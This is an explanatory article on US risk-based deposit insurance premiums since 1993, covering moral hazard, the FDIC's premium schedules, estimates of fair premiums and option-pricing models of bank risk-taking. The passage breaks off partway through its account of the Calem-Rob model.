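# Did risk-based deposit insurance premiums change bank risk-taking in the United States?

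## Why did US deposit insurance premiums begin to depend on bank risk?

Deposit insurance guarantees that depositors will get their money back, up to a limit, if their bank fails. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency that Congress created in 1933, has insured deposits since 1934. The limit per depositor at each insured bank was $100,000 from 1980 and is now at least $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC covers insured depositors' losses from a fund that banks pay premiums into. For almost sixty years, every bank paid the same rate. In January 1993, the FDIC began charging riskier banks more, and researchers still disagree about whether this made banks take less risk.

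A bank's deposit insurance premium (officially an "assessment") is its assessment rate multiplied by its assessment base, according to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 2008 banking crisis. Until 2011 the base was, with some adjustments, the bank's domestic deposits. Since then it has been roughly the bank's total assets minus its tangible equity. Regulators quote the rate in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so each basis point adds one cent a year for every $100 of the base. A bank with a base of $500 million and a rate of 23 basis points owes $1.15 million a year, and each further basis point adds $50,000.

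### How insured deposits encourage risk

Lenders normally want a higher return from a risky business. Insured depositors have no reason to ask for one because their money is safe even if the bank fails, so the bank can take more risk without paying them more. This is a case of moral hazard, the tendency of an insured party to take more risk because someone else bears part of the loss.

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $95 of insured deposits that pay no interest and $5 from its owners. The bank can make safe loans that will be worth $102 at the end of the year, or take a gamble that will be worth $115 or $85 with equal chances. The gamble is the worse investment because it will be worth only $100 on average.

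| | Safe loans | Gamble, good outcome | Gamble, bad outcome | Gamble, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of assets | $102 | $115 | $85 | $100 |
| Depositors receive | $95 | $95 | $95 | $95 |
| Owners receive | $7 | $20 | $0 | $10 |
| Insurer pays | $0 | $0 | $10 | $5 |

Owners who care only about their average return will pick the gamble, because it brings them $10 instead of $7. The insurer pays for both their extra $3 and the $2 that the gamble wastes.

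Without insurance, depositors would deter the gamble by demanding a higher return. Facing an even chance of getting back only $85, they would need a promise of $105 in the good outcome to break even on average, which would cut the owners' average return from the gamble to $5. An insurer could produce the same result by charging the owners $5 up front for taking the gamble. That $5 is the insurer's expected loss, and a premium equal to the expected loss is called "actuarially fair". A flat premium doesn't deter the gamble, because the owners pay the same amount if they make the safe loans. Whether the premium is 8 cents or 80 cents, the gamble's average return is still $3 higher.

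A chapter written mostly by FDIC staff in the Treasury Department's *Modernizing the Financial System* (1991) describes this mechanism and gives reasons why real banks gamble less than the example implies. Large depositors and other creditors above the insurance limit can still lose money, so they keep some watch on the bank. Supervisors also examine the bank and can fine it or order it to stop a practice. To the extent that these burdens fall more heavily on risky banks, supervision already works like an implicit risk-based premium.

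Owners' capital also affects whether a bank gambles. If the same bank had $15 of capital and $85 of deposits, its owners would bear the entire loss from a bad outcome. The gamble would then bring them $15 on average, compared with $17 from the safe loans, so they would choose the safe loans. This is one reason capital figures prominently in schemes for pricing a bank's risk.

### The flat rate and the losses of the 1980s

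The original rate was one twelfth of 1 percent of deposits, or about 8.3 basis points. Most banks paid much less in most years because, from 1950, the FDIC returned part of its income to them as credits. Konstas's *A Moving-Average Formula for Calculating Deposit Insurance Assessments* shows that these credits cut the effective rate to less than half the official rate in every year but one between 1950 and 1980.

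Premiums could be that low because banks seldom failed. According to the FDIC, annual failures rarely reached double digits between 1940 and 1980. Ten insured banks failed in 1980, and the FDIC's timeline *The 1980's* puts the insurance fund at $11 billion that year. Failures then rose to a record 280 in 1988. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* (2024) counts more than 1,600 insured banks that closed or needed the agency's financial help between 1980 and 1994.

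The insurance fund's losses stayed below $1 billion a year through 1983. In 1984 they more than doubled and exceeded premium income, which ended the credits. In 1988 they reached $7.4 billion, and the FDIC had its first net operating loss. For 1991, Konstas reports estimated losses of $16.3 billion and a fund deficit of $7.0 billion.

It is hard to say how much of this the flat premium caused. Farm banks in the Midwest, oil lenders in the Southwest and real estate lenders in the Northeast and California all got into trouble during the decade, and a bank in an oil town could fail without seeking unusual risk. But the losses made the flat rate much harder to defend, because the remaining banks had to refill the fund. Congress and the FDIC raised the rate for banks to 12 basis points in 1990, 19.5 in January 1991 and 23 by May 1992. By then a careful bank was paying nearly three times the old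 official rate, largely to cover other banks' losses.

Savings institutions, or thrifts, had a separate federal insurer, and their crisis was so severe that Congress abolished that insurer in 1989. The law that did so, the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, gave the FDIC two funds to run: the Bank Insurance Fund (BIF), mainly for banks, and the Savings Association Insurance Fund (SAIF), mainly for thrifts. The funds stayed separate until 2006. The Act also set a target of 1.25 percent for each fund's reserve ratio, which is its balance as a share of insured deposits. Both funds were far below this target. When the FDIC (1992) proposed higher premiums in May 1992, it estimated that the BIF had ended 1991 with a deficit of about $7 billion and the SAIF with a balance of about zero.

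### The FDIC's 1990 study

The 1989 Act also required the FDIC to study risk-based premiums and report to Congress. The FDIC had already looked at the idea in 1983 and 1986, but it had no legal authority to charge banks different rates (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020, *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*).

The FDIC's *A Study of the Desirability and Feasibility of a Risk-Based Deposit Insurance* (December 1990) recommended that Congress authorize risk-based premiums. The FDIC argued that they were "not a panacea" and could not replace supervision or adequate capital, but would reduce safe banks' subsidy to risky ones and give every bank a financial reason to control its risks. Its other recommendations were mostly to consult interested groups and other agencies, fit the premiums in with wider reforms, and take care that higher charges did not push struggling banks into failure.

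The study left the design open between two main candidates. One would have brought in private insurers. Under a bill then before the Senate, the FDIC would buy cover from them for 10 percent of its risk on each large bank and base the bank's premium on the price they set. The other candidate used the bank's own accounts. It started from the ratio of capital to assets and corrected for banks that had set aside too little against bad loans:

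Adjusted capital ratio = (core capital − shortfall in loan-loss reserves) ÷ total assets

In the study's worked example, a bank has $300 million of assets, $15 million of core capital and $10 million of loans in arrears. It should hold reserves equal to half of those loans, or $5 million, but it holds $3 million. The $2 million shortfall is subtracted from its capital, which lowers its capital ratio from 5.0 to 4.3 percent. An illustrative schedule set premiums from 12 basis points for banks with the most capital to 24.5 for those with very little. It would have raised about as much money as a flat rate of 19.5 basis points. Premiums for neighbouring groups differed by a basis point or less, because FDIC staff wanted banks to be able to reach the next lower premium.

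Measuring risk early enough was the harder problem. A bank knows more about its borrowers than any insurer can, and the accounting figures that best predict failure mostly reflect problems that have already occurred. The study describes a statistical model, built on data from the end of 1983, that classified about a fifth of all banks as high-risk. That group included about 90 percent of the banks that failed in 1984, but only about 60 percent of those that failed in 1985.

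So a workable system would have to rely largely on signs of trouble that had already appeared. Critics objected that such a charge would come too late to prevent the risk. The FDIC replied that a lender who knows a penalty will follow bad loans has a reason to avoid making them. That seems right, but only if the penalty is large enough to notice. The study nevertheless favoured a "relatively modest risk penalty", because a heavy charge would probably cause a bank already in difficulty to fail, banks could not switch to another insurer, and risk was difficult to detect early.

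### What Congress required in 1991

A year later, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA), which became law on 19 December, required the FDIC to have a risk-based system in place by 1 January 1994. In setting a bank's premium, the agency had to consider the risks in different kinds and concentrations of assets and liabilities, the likely size of any loss to the fund, and any other factors it found relevant.

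Premiums could also take account of how much money the BIF needed. Konstas notes that the Act required them to average 23 basis points until the fund had recovered, so the new schedule had to refill the fund as well as sort banks by risk.

FDICIA also introduced prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls. The capital categories used for this took effect in December 1992, weeks before the first risk-based premiums, so the effects of the two policies are hard to tell apart.

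### How the FDIC sorted banks from 1993

The FDIC introduced risk-based premiums on 1 January 1993, a year before the deadline, under a transitional system. It made that system permanent in 1994 with almost no changes. A bank's rate depended on two measures.

The first was the bank's capital group, which the FDIC defined using the thresholds from prompt corrective action. A "well capitalized" bank had total capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets (a total in which safer assets count for less), and core capital of at least 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets and 5 percent of its unweighted assets. For an "adequately capitalized" bank, the three minimums were generally 8, 4 and 4 percent. Banks that met neither standard went into the third group.

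The second measure was the judgment of supervisors. After examining a bank, they give it a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). CAMELS stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and, since the mid-1990s, sensitivity to market risk. The FDIC relied heavily on this rating to place each bank in one of three subgroups, though it could also consider other information. Combining the three capital groups with the three subgroups gave nine categories.

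| Capital group | A: usually CAMELS 1 or 2 | B: usually CAMELS 3 | C: usually CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Well capitalized | 1A | 1B | 1C |
| 2: Adequately capitalized | 2A | 2B | 2C |
| 3: Less than adequately capitalized | 3A | 3B | 3C |

Banks in 1A paid the least and banks in 3C the most, with a range between them of only 8 basis points at first.

When the FDIC (1992) adopted the system that September, it explained why it used both capital ratios and examination ratings. A capital ratio shows a weak bank exactly what it must do to pay less. But capital alone doesn't reflect many risks, such as careless lending that has not yet produced losses, and examiners are better placed to spot them. The 1990 study had expressed more caution about using examination ratings to set premiums. Once a rating can raise a bank's premium, its managers have a reason to argue with examiners and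 to tell them less.

### Charging fairly and changing behaviour

According to Garnett and colleagues, the FDIC said the new system should be fair and easy to understand, avoid unduly burdening weak institutions, raise enough revenue to rebuild the fund, and strengthen banks' financial incentive to stay sound. These aims conflict to some extent, because a larger gap between the best and worst premium rates strengthens the incentive but also places a heavier burden on weak banks.

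Risk-based premiums were meant both to be fairer and to give banks an incentive to behave more safely. The FDIC's chairman, Andrew Hove, treated these aims as one when he announced the system, speaking of making it fairer by "rewarding well-run institutions and encouraging weak institutions to improve". The FDIC had distinguished them in a footnote to its 1990 study. Premiums and supervision both aim to make banks behave more safely, it wrote, but premiums are also meant to make riskier banks pay more of the cost they impose on the fund.

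A risk-based premium can be fairer without changing how banks behave. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example adds $1 to the premium of a bank that gambles. This is fairer because the bank now pays part of the $5 that its gamble costs the insurer on average. But its owners still expect $9 from the gamble and $7 from the safe loans, so they gamble. If the surcharge rises to $4, they stop, and the insurer collects no surcharge. The amount that risky banks pay is therefore a poor guide to how much risk the premiums have prevented. Comparing premiums with expected losses shows whether they are fair, but deterrence can be judged only from what banks did when the price of risk changed.

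The FDIC was itself unsure whether the incentive was strong enough. On 15 December 1992, about two weeks before the system began, it asked the public whether to widen the range of rates to give weak banks more reason to improve (FDIC 1992).

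## How much more did a risky bank pay?

Of the 96 commenters who answered the FDIC's question, 75 favoured a wider range of rates. The agency agreed in principle, but in June 1993 it left the range at 8 basis points because it did not want to raise rates sharply for weak banks. It explained this decision in *Assessments* (1995), the rule that widened the range.

Between 1993 and 2006 the FDIC used three premium schedules, all with the same nine categories. *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2020) gives the rates in each schedule, in basis points a year.

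| Category | 1993 to mid-1995 | Late 1995 (BIF only) | 1996 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| 1B | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| 1C | 29 | 21 | 17 |
| 2A | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| 2B | 29 | 14 | 10 |
| 2C | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| 3A | 29 | 14 | 10 |
| 3B | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| 3C | 31 | 31 | 27 |

Members of SAIF, the thrift fund, stayed on the first schedule until the end of 1996 because their fund took longer to recover. As a result, similar institutions paid different premiums for six quarters. Garnett and colleagues write at one point that the safest institutions paid 27 basis points before the cuts, but their table and Shoukry's both give 23.

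In 1993, a bank with a base of $500 million paid $1.55 million a year if it was in 3C, about a third more than in 1A. From 1996 it paid no premium in 1A and $1.35 million in 3C. (Banks also paid a separate charge to service bonds left over from the thrift crisis, but that charge did not depend on risk.)

The gap between the lowest and highest premiums more than tripled in 1995, from 8 basis points to 27, but the first step down from 1A did not change. A 1A bank whose supervisory rating slipped from 2 to 3, or whose capital fell into the second group, paid 3 basis points more under all of these schedules, or $150,000 a year for the $500 million bank. The FDIC instead widened the gaps between riskier groups. A well-capitalized bank whose CAMELS rating went from 3 to 4 paid 3 basis points more in 1993 and 14 more from 1995. Some bankers disliked this because it gave more weight to examiners'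 judgment, which they considered subjective.

### How many banks paid more than the minimum?

By the end of 1995 very few did. Shoukry reports the share of institutions in each category on 31 December 1995:

| Category | BIF members | SAIF members |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| 1B | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| 1C | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 2A | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 2B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2C | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 3A | 0.0% | 0.0% |
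| 3B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3C | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the BIF members outside 1A were in 1B or 2A, where the surcharge was still 3 basis points. Only 1.6 percent were in categories whose surcharge had grown in 1995. The wider range could still matter to a 1A bank considering a risk large enough to move it into one of those categories.

Banks were less concentrated in 1A at the start. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, told the FDIC in 1995 that 1A banks had grown from 60 percent of the industry in 1993 to 90 percent. This roughly fits the average rate of 24.4 basis points that Konstas reports for 1993. If 40 percent of deposits were in banks that paid an extra 3.5 basis points or so, the average would be 1.4 basis points above the minimum. By the first half of 1995 the average had fallen to 23.2, so almost no banks were paying a significant surcharge.

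The Association took the move into 1A as evidence that the 8-point range already gave banks a strong incentive. But bank profits also recovered sharply in these years. Shoukry notes that the FDIC's list of problem institutions shrank from more than 1,000 in the fall of 1992 to 472 at the end of 1993. Many banks would probably have reached 1A even under a flat premium.

Garnett and colleagues put the share of banks in 1A, the lowest risk category, at about 95 percent for 1997 to 2006. Wells Fargo had complained in 1995 that 90 percent of banks did not belong in that category. Banks within 1A differed in risk, but the schedule set the same rate for all of them.

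### Why the range was so narrow

Part of the explanation is that premiums had to average at least 23 basis points until the BIF recovered. If 60 percent of deposits were in 1A banks and the FDIC cut their rate to 15 basis points, the remaining banks would have to pay 35 on average to keep the overall average at 23. If 90 percent of deposits were in 1A banks, the others would have to pay 95. On paper, then, the FDIC could charge safe banks noticeably less at first, but this became much harder as more banks qualified for the lower rate.

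This rule set a minimum for revenue but no maximum for any bank's rate. The FDIC could have kept 1A banks at 23 basis points and charged 3C banks 60 or 100. The Senate Banking Committee had declined to cap premiums at 30 basis points when it drafted the law. The highest rate stayed at 31 because the FDIC still worried about weak banks, as it had in its 1990 study.

That worry was reasonable. At a premium of 100 basis points, a bank in 3C with $500 million of deposits and $15 million of capital left would pay $5 million a year, or a third of its capital. According to Garnett and colleagues, the agency accepted that safe banks would therefore keep paying for some of the risk of weak ones, and considered the narrow range a reasonable first step away from the flat rate.

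Some bankers thought even modest surcharges were unfair. The California Bankers Association argued in 1995 that a local recession could push a sound bank into a worse category when it could least afford to pay. It compared this to raising someone's health insurance premium once they fall ill. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for a bank in a depressed region but much less so for one that got into trouble through its own lending, and the nine categories did not distinguish between the two.

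The FDIC also considered a discount for the safest banks. Before making the system permanent, it asked whether to separate a "minimal risk" category from 1A, because it expected most banks to be in 1A and feared they would have little reason to become safer. According to Garnett and colleagues, 108 letters addressed the idea. Most of the writers supported it, but they did not agree on how to define minimal risk. The FDIC had suggested using private debt ratings but dropped that idea after objections. It rejected the category because of the disagreement over the definition and because a discount would have meant higher rates for all other banks as long as the fund needed the money.

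### What changed when the fund recovered

The BIF reached its target in May 1995, years ahead of schedule, and the revenue rule stopped applying. The FDIC could then widen the range of rates by charging safe banks less. It cut rates for every category except 3C and refunded $1.5 billion that banks had already paid at the old rates, according to its *Quarterly Banking Profile* (1995).

Weak banks could still suffer indirectly, because rivals paying 4 basis points could offer better terms to depositors and borrowers. The FDIC simulated this, pessimistically assuming that weak banks would have to absorb the entire increase in the range as a higher cost of funds. It found very few failures beyond those its supervisors already expected. This makes the caution of 1993 look somewhat excessive in hindsight. However, the simulation tested a range of 27 basis points in the much healthier industry of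 1995, so we can't infer from it what a range of 100 would have done in 1993.

Of the 357 commenters who discussed the wider range, 298 supported it, 40 thought it too wide and 12 too narrow. The bigger dispute was over the level of premiums. The American Bankers Association argued that the FDIC could not charge any bank, however risky, while the fund could stay at 1.25 percent of insured deposits on its investment income alone. It thought banks would still have a reason to be careful, because they could not know when the fund would need money again. The FDIC replied that Congress had also required a system that charged for risk, and that a zero rate for everyone would make this requirement meaningless. It calculated that an average rate of 4 to 13 basis points would have covered its costs over most of its history, and chose a schedule at the low end.

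That position lasted about four months for 1A banks. The FDIC had given itself the power to shift the whole schedule by up to 5 basis points without seeking public comment again. It used this power that December, in a notice in the Federal Register (1995), to cut every rate by 4 basis points from January 1996. Banks in 1A then owed only the legal minimum of $2,000 a year.

On 30 September 1996, Congress made the zero rate compulsory through the Deposit Insurance Funds Act, which prohibited the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated institutions while their fund was at or above its target. Garnett and colleagues attribute the zero rate to this Act, but the FDIC had introduced it for BIF members nine months earlier. The Act prevented the agency from reversing it. The ban lasted until Congress changed the law in 2006, and it covered even banks that had never paid into the fund. The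 FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, told Congress in 2005 that more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion in deposits without ever having paid a premium.

Pennacchi (2002), in *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles*, points out that one set of rates can't both maintain an insurance fund's balance and reflect each bank's risk. The balance depends on how many banks have failed in the past, while a risk-based premium should depend on how likely a particular bank is to fail in the future. Konstas simulated a rule that kept the fund at 1.25 percent every year from 1940. The average premium would have fallen from 62.8 basis points in 1991 to zero in 1992, even though banks had not suddenly become safe. Shaffer (1997), in *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, estimated that a steady average of between about 9 and 15 basis points would have been sustainable over the long run. The actual average fell from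 well above that range in early 1995 to 4.4 basis points later that year.

### Premiums compared with failures

The FDIC later sorted BIF members into the nine categories for each quarter from 1985 to 2000 (retrospectively for the years before 1993) and calculated the share in each category that failed within five years. Garnett and colleagues report a rate of 0.77 percent for 1A and 28.84 percent for 3C. A bank in 3C was therefore about 37 times as likely to fail as a bank in 1A, while its premium in 1993 was 1.35 times as high.

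These rates allow a rough estimate of the actuarially fair premium in each category:

Fair annual premium = (five-year failure rate ÷ 5) × insurer's loss as a share of deposits

A 1A bank has a 0.154 percent chance of failing each year. If the FDIC loses 15 percent of a failed bank's deposits, its expected annual loss on a 1A bank is 0.023 percent of deposits, so the fair premium is about 2 basis points. A 3C bank has a 5.77 percent chance of failing each year, so at the same loss rate its fair premium is about 87 basis points.

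The 15 percent is an illustrative assumption. Pennacchi cites average losses from 1934 to 1997 of 6.6 percent of assets at failed banks that ranked 51st to 100th in size, and 3.2 percent at those in the top 50. Judging by these two figures, losses are proportionally heavier at smaller banks. Most banks that failed were much smaller than these, so 6.6 percent is probably too low for a typical failure. The table shows results for both 6.6 and 15 percent and, for simplicity, treats the 6.6 percent as a share of deposits.

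| Category | Failed within five years | Fair premium, 6.6% loss | Fair premium, 15% loss | Actual rate, 1993 | Actual rate, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0.77% | 1 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| 1B | 2.67% | 4 | 8 | 26 | 3 |
| 1C | 6.78% | 9 | 20 | 29 | 17 |
| 2A | 2.03% | 3 | 6 | 26 | 3 |
| 2B | 5.51% | 7 | 17 | 29 | 10 |
| 2C | 14.43% | 19 | 43 | 30 | 24 |
| 3A | 2.30% | 3 | 7 | 29 | 10 |
| 3B | 7.10% | 9 | 21 | 30 | 24 |
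| 3C | 28.84% | 38 | 87 | 31 | 27 |

With a 15 percent loss, the 1993 rates were too high in seven of the nine categories and too low in 2C and 3C, as one would expect from a schedule designed to refill an empty fund. The 1996 rates were much closer to the estimates in the middle of the table. For example, banks in 1C paid 17 basis points against an estimate of 20, and banks in 3B paid 24 against an estimate of 21. The big shortfall was in 3C, where banks paid less than a third of the estimate.

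The 3-basis-point step from 1A to 1B looks more reasonable than the overall range, compared with an estimated 6 basis points if the loss is 15 percent and 2.5 if it is 6.6 percent. The criticism that premiums were far too flat therefore applies mainly to banks already in serious trouble. When a healthy bank became slightly less healthy, the surcharge was small largely because the expected cost to the insurer was also small.

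The original 8-point range matches the difference in expected losses between 1A and 3C only if the FDIC loses about 1.4 percent of deposits when a bank fails. That loss rate is below even the average for the 50 largest banks, so the range was too narrow on any plausible assumption. The 27-point range matches the difference at a loss rate of about 4.8 percent, which is low for most banks, though perhaps not for the very largest.

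These estimates are rough. Dividing a five-year rate by five treats the risk as constant, but a 3C bank is likely to either fail quickly or recover and move to a better category, so its annual risk while in 3C is probably higher than 5.77 percent. Many of the 1A banks that failed must have moved into worse categories first, and would have been paying higher premiums by then. Both points suggest the range of fair premiums was wider than the table implies. However, the data include the crisis of the late 1980s, so the estimates are probably too high for a calm decade.

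### Published estimates of fair premiums

More careful estimates of the fair range were also far above 8 basis points. In 1995 the FDIC relied on a study that Gary Fissel had published in its journal the year before. Fissel predicted how long each bank in existence on 1 January 1993 would survive, using a proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each characteristic of a bank raises or lowers its chance of failing at any given time. He then calculated the annual premium that would cover the expected cost of each bank's failure. The gap between the 1A and 3C premiums was around 100 basis points. The FDIC found that the great majority of other pricing studies also supported a range wider than 8 basis points, although their figures varied and small changes in assumptions could change them a lot.

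Pennacchi used share prices to estimate the expected cost to the insurer of each of 42 banks and bank holding companies whose shares were listed throughout 1987 to 1996. He first inferred the value and volatility of each bank's assets, relative to its debts, from the value and volatility of its shares. Then he simulated many possible futures and counted a failure whenever the debts exceeded the assets at the end of a year. To get the expected cost, he multiplied the chance of failure by the loss rates for large banks.

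The expected cost averaged 7.9 basis points of total liabilities, but few banks were near the average. Half had an expected cost below 1 basis point, while Riggs National's was 67 and Cullen/Frost's was 94. The average fell to 3.3 basis points in a simulation of long-run conditions, which supports the suspicion that data from the crisis years overstate normal risk.

These figures probably understate the differences between banks. The sample includes only banks that survived the whole decade, so the worst cases are missing, and Pennacchi based each bank's volatility on share prices from 1996, when the industry was healthy. The model can also be wrong about a particular bank. Riggs and Cullen/Frost both survived, but that alone doesn't show their estimates were too high, because a bank with a high chance of failing may still survive.

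A private insurer would charge more than the expected cost, because banks tend to fail together in recessions, when losses are hardest to bear. Allowing for this raised Pennacchi's average premium from 7.9 to 12.1 basis points. It also made premiums vary more from year to year, and they were highest when banks were weakest. The FDIC had kept its range of premiums narrow to avoid that hardship.

Pennacchi proposed smoothing these swings with overlapping contracts. A bank might have five five-year contracts, each covering a fifth of its deposits, and the insurer would reprice one a year. For the 42 banks, this would have cut the typical year-to-year variation in premiums (the standard deviation) from 18 basis points to 7.3. The average premium would have risen from 12.1 basis points to 16, because the insurer would be carrying more of the risk of a downturn. A bank that became riskier would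 still pay the full price eventually, but only a fifth of its cover would be repriced in the first year. A bank has more reason to take risks when its premium responds slowly, so Pennacchi suggested that regulators might need to limit the length of the contracts.

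## How large must a premium difference be to deter risk?

Estimates of fair premiums show what a risky bank costs the insurer. They don't show how much the insurer must charge to change the bank's behaviour, because the owners compare the charge with their own gain from the risk. A higher premium deters a risk only if it costs the bank more than the bank would lose by becoming safer:

Extra premium the owners expect to pay > gain the owners expect from the risk

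If a risk has a one-in-three chance of triggering a 3-basis-point surcharge, the surcharge deters no more than a guaranteed 1-basis-point charge would. Shoukry later used data from 1995 and 1996 to estimate whether actual premiums met this condition.

### Why a fair premium may not deter

In the earlier example, a $4 surcharge stopped the gamble even though the fair charge was $5, because the gamble wasted $2 and so brought the owners only $3. In general:

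Owners' gain = insurer's expected loss + change in the average value of the assets

When a risk is a bad investment, a premium can therefore be well below the fair level and still deter it.

A fair charge can also fail to deter a gamble. If the gamble instead pays $125 or $85, it is worth $105 on average. The owners then gain $8 from it, so a fair charge of $5 doesn't stop them. It probably shouldn't, since the gamble is worth more than the safe loans even after covering the insurer's loss.

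A flat premium that is fair only on average is more worrying. *The Fair Value of the Federal Deposit Insurance Guarantee* (Ruud, 2007) estimated from 2004 data that five years of insurance for every FDIC member was worth about $4 billion. That is about 2 basis points a year on the $4.1 trillion of deposits that the FDIC insured at the end of 2006. A flat premium at that rate would have been roughly fair for the industry as a whole, but it would not have deterred any bank from taking more risk, because the bank's premium rate would have stayed the same.

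### Deposit insurance as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, which is valuable if the market price falls below it. Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, treated deposit insurance as a put option. If a bank's assets are worth less than its deposits, the owners can leave the assets to the insurer, which pays the depositors in full. This right becomes more valuable as the assets become more volatile, because the owners keep the large gains and the insurer bears the large losses.

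Without dividends, the formula that Laeven (2002), in *Bank Risk and Deposit Insurance*, gives for the value of the insurance is:

g = Φ(σ√T − h) − (V/D) × Φ(−h)

h = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] ÷ (σ√T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | Value of the insurance per dollar of deposits |
| V | Market value of the bank's assets today |
| D | The bank's deposits |
| σ | Volatility: the standard deviation of the assets' annual return |
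| T | Years until the insurer next audits the bank |
| Φ(x) | Probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below x |
| ln | Natural logarithm |
| h | An intermediate quantity, which is larger when the bank is further from insolvency |

The first term, Φ(σ√T − h), is the probability that the assets will be worth less than the deposits at the audit. The second term subtracts what the insurer expects to recover from the assets in those cases. Both terms use the standard option-pricing convention that assets grow on average at the risk-free interest rate.

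The formula assumes that deposits are the bank's only debt and the insurance covers both principal and interest. It also assumes that asset values follow geometric Brownian motion, meaning they move continuously and randomly, with normally distributed percentage changes.

Suppose deposits equal 95 percent of assets and the next audit is a year away. Then V/D is 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.0526, and T is 1. At a volatility of 4 percent:

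h = (0.0513 + 0.0008) ÷ 0.04 = 1.302

g = Φ(−1.262) − 1.0526 × Φ(−1.302) = 0.1034 − 1.0526 × 0.0964 = 0.0019

The insurance is worth about 19 cents per $100 of deposits, or 19 basis points. The same calculation at other volatilities gives:

| Volatility | Chance of insolvency at the audit | Value of insurance (basis points of deposits) | Gain over 2% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.3 | – |
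| 3% | 4.5% | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| 4% | 10.3% | 19.4 | 19.1 |

For a bank with $500 million of deposits, doubling volatility from 2 to 4 percent is worth about $950,000 a year to the owners. A premium increase of 3 basis points would offset $150,000 of that gain. The full 8-basis-point range of 1993 would offset $400,000, so even a bank that moved straight from the best category to the worst would have kept more than half. The 1996 schedule could have offset the entire gain, but only for a bank that fell into one of the three categories with the highest rates.

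Smaller increases in risk are easier to deter. A surcharge of 3 basis points that the bank is certain to pay offsets the gain from raising volatility from 2 percent to about 2.7 percent, and a surcharge of 8 basis points offsets the gain from raising it to about 3.3 percent. The gain grows faster than the risk. Going from 2 to 3 percent adds about 5 basis points, and going from 3 to 4 percent adds another 14. A schedule with small steps may therefore deter a bank from becoming slightly riskier but not from becoming much riskier.

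Deposit insurance is also worth more to a bank when audits are further apart. If the bank in the example kept its volatility at 2 percent but the next audit was five years away, its insurance would be worth about 29 basis points, or nearly 6 basis points a year instead of 0.3. Ruud describes deposit insurance as a "callable" put because the insurer can end it by closing the bank. With continuous and perfectly accurate monitoring, the insurance would cost almost nothing, since the authorities would close every bank before its debts exceeded its assets. In practice, they examine banks about once a year and can misjudge what the assets are worth.

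Laeven applied the formula to 144 listed banks in 14 economies between 1991 and 1998, inferring asset values and volatility from share prices. The estimated value of insurance was higher in countries that had banking crises, and it helped somewhat to predict which banks would get into trouble. That supports using the formula to rank banks, but its exact values are less reliable because bank loans usually lose a little and occasionally lose a lot, and a normal distribution can understate the chance of very large losses.

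### What else discourages a bank from gambling

Owners are also less tempted to gamble when they have more of their own capital at stake. Merton's formula shows how much this changes the gain from doubling volatility, again with a year until the audit:

| Deposits as a share of assets | Value at 2% volatility | Value at 4% volatility | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
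| 98% | 16.5 | 79.3 | 62.8 |

All values are in basis points of deposits. A 3-point surcharge that is certain to apply is about five times the gain for the bank with 10 percent capital, but even a 27-point surcharge is less than half the gain for the bank with 2 percent capital.

This makes the small step out of 1A look more sensible, since many banks in that category had little to gain from extra risk. But a bank with 5 percent capital could still qualify as well capitalized if its risk-weighted ratios were high enough, and such a bank would gain 19 basis points. The relevant capital is also measured with assets valued at market prices, so a bank with hidden loan losses may appear to belong in the first row of the table when it belongs in the third.

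If a bank fails, its owners also lose the future profits that its licence, customers and reputation would have brought in. Economists call the present value of those profits the bank's franchise value (or charter value), and it doesn't appear in the bank's accounts.

In the 95 percent example, doubling volatility raises the chance of insolvency by about 9.8 percentage points, so the owners' expected loss is about 9.8 percent of the franchise's value. With a flat premium, this loss exceeds the 19-basis-point gain if the franchise is worth more than about 1.9 percent of deposits, or $9.7 million for the $500 million bank. If the bank is sure to pay a surcharge for the added risk, the threshold falls to $8.2 million with a surcharge of 3 basis points and to $5.6 million with one of 8 basis points.

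So a surcharge doesn't have to offset the whole gain by itself. If a bank's franchise is worth $9 million, 3 basis points are enough to change its decision. If the franchise is worth $2 million, 8 basis points are not enough, and if it is worth $20 million, the bank would stay safe without a surcharge. The effect of a small premium difference depends on how many banks are close to the threshold, which the formula doesn't show.

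### When a surcharge makes weak banks riskier

A surcharge also reduces a bank's future profits, and so its franchise value, which gives it less to lose by taking risks. In *The Impact of Capital-Based Regulation on Bank Risk-Taking*, Calem and Rob (1997) built a model in which this effect outweighs the deterrent at weak banks.

Each year, the bank in their model divides its assets between Treasury bills and risky loans. Good results let it pay dividends. After bad results it must keep all its earnings to rebuild its capital, and if its losses exceed its capital it closes and the owners get nothing. The bank chooses the portfolio that maximizes its value to the owners:

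W(C) = maximum over R of {expected dividends + δ × expected W(next year's capital)}

Here C is the bank's capital as a share of its assets, R is the share of assets in risky loans, W(C) is the value of the bank to its owners, and δ is the discount factor, which converts next year's value into today's. W is zero if the bank fails. W includes all future dividends, so the model accounts for franchise value as well as the gain from passing losses to the insurer.

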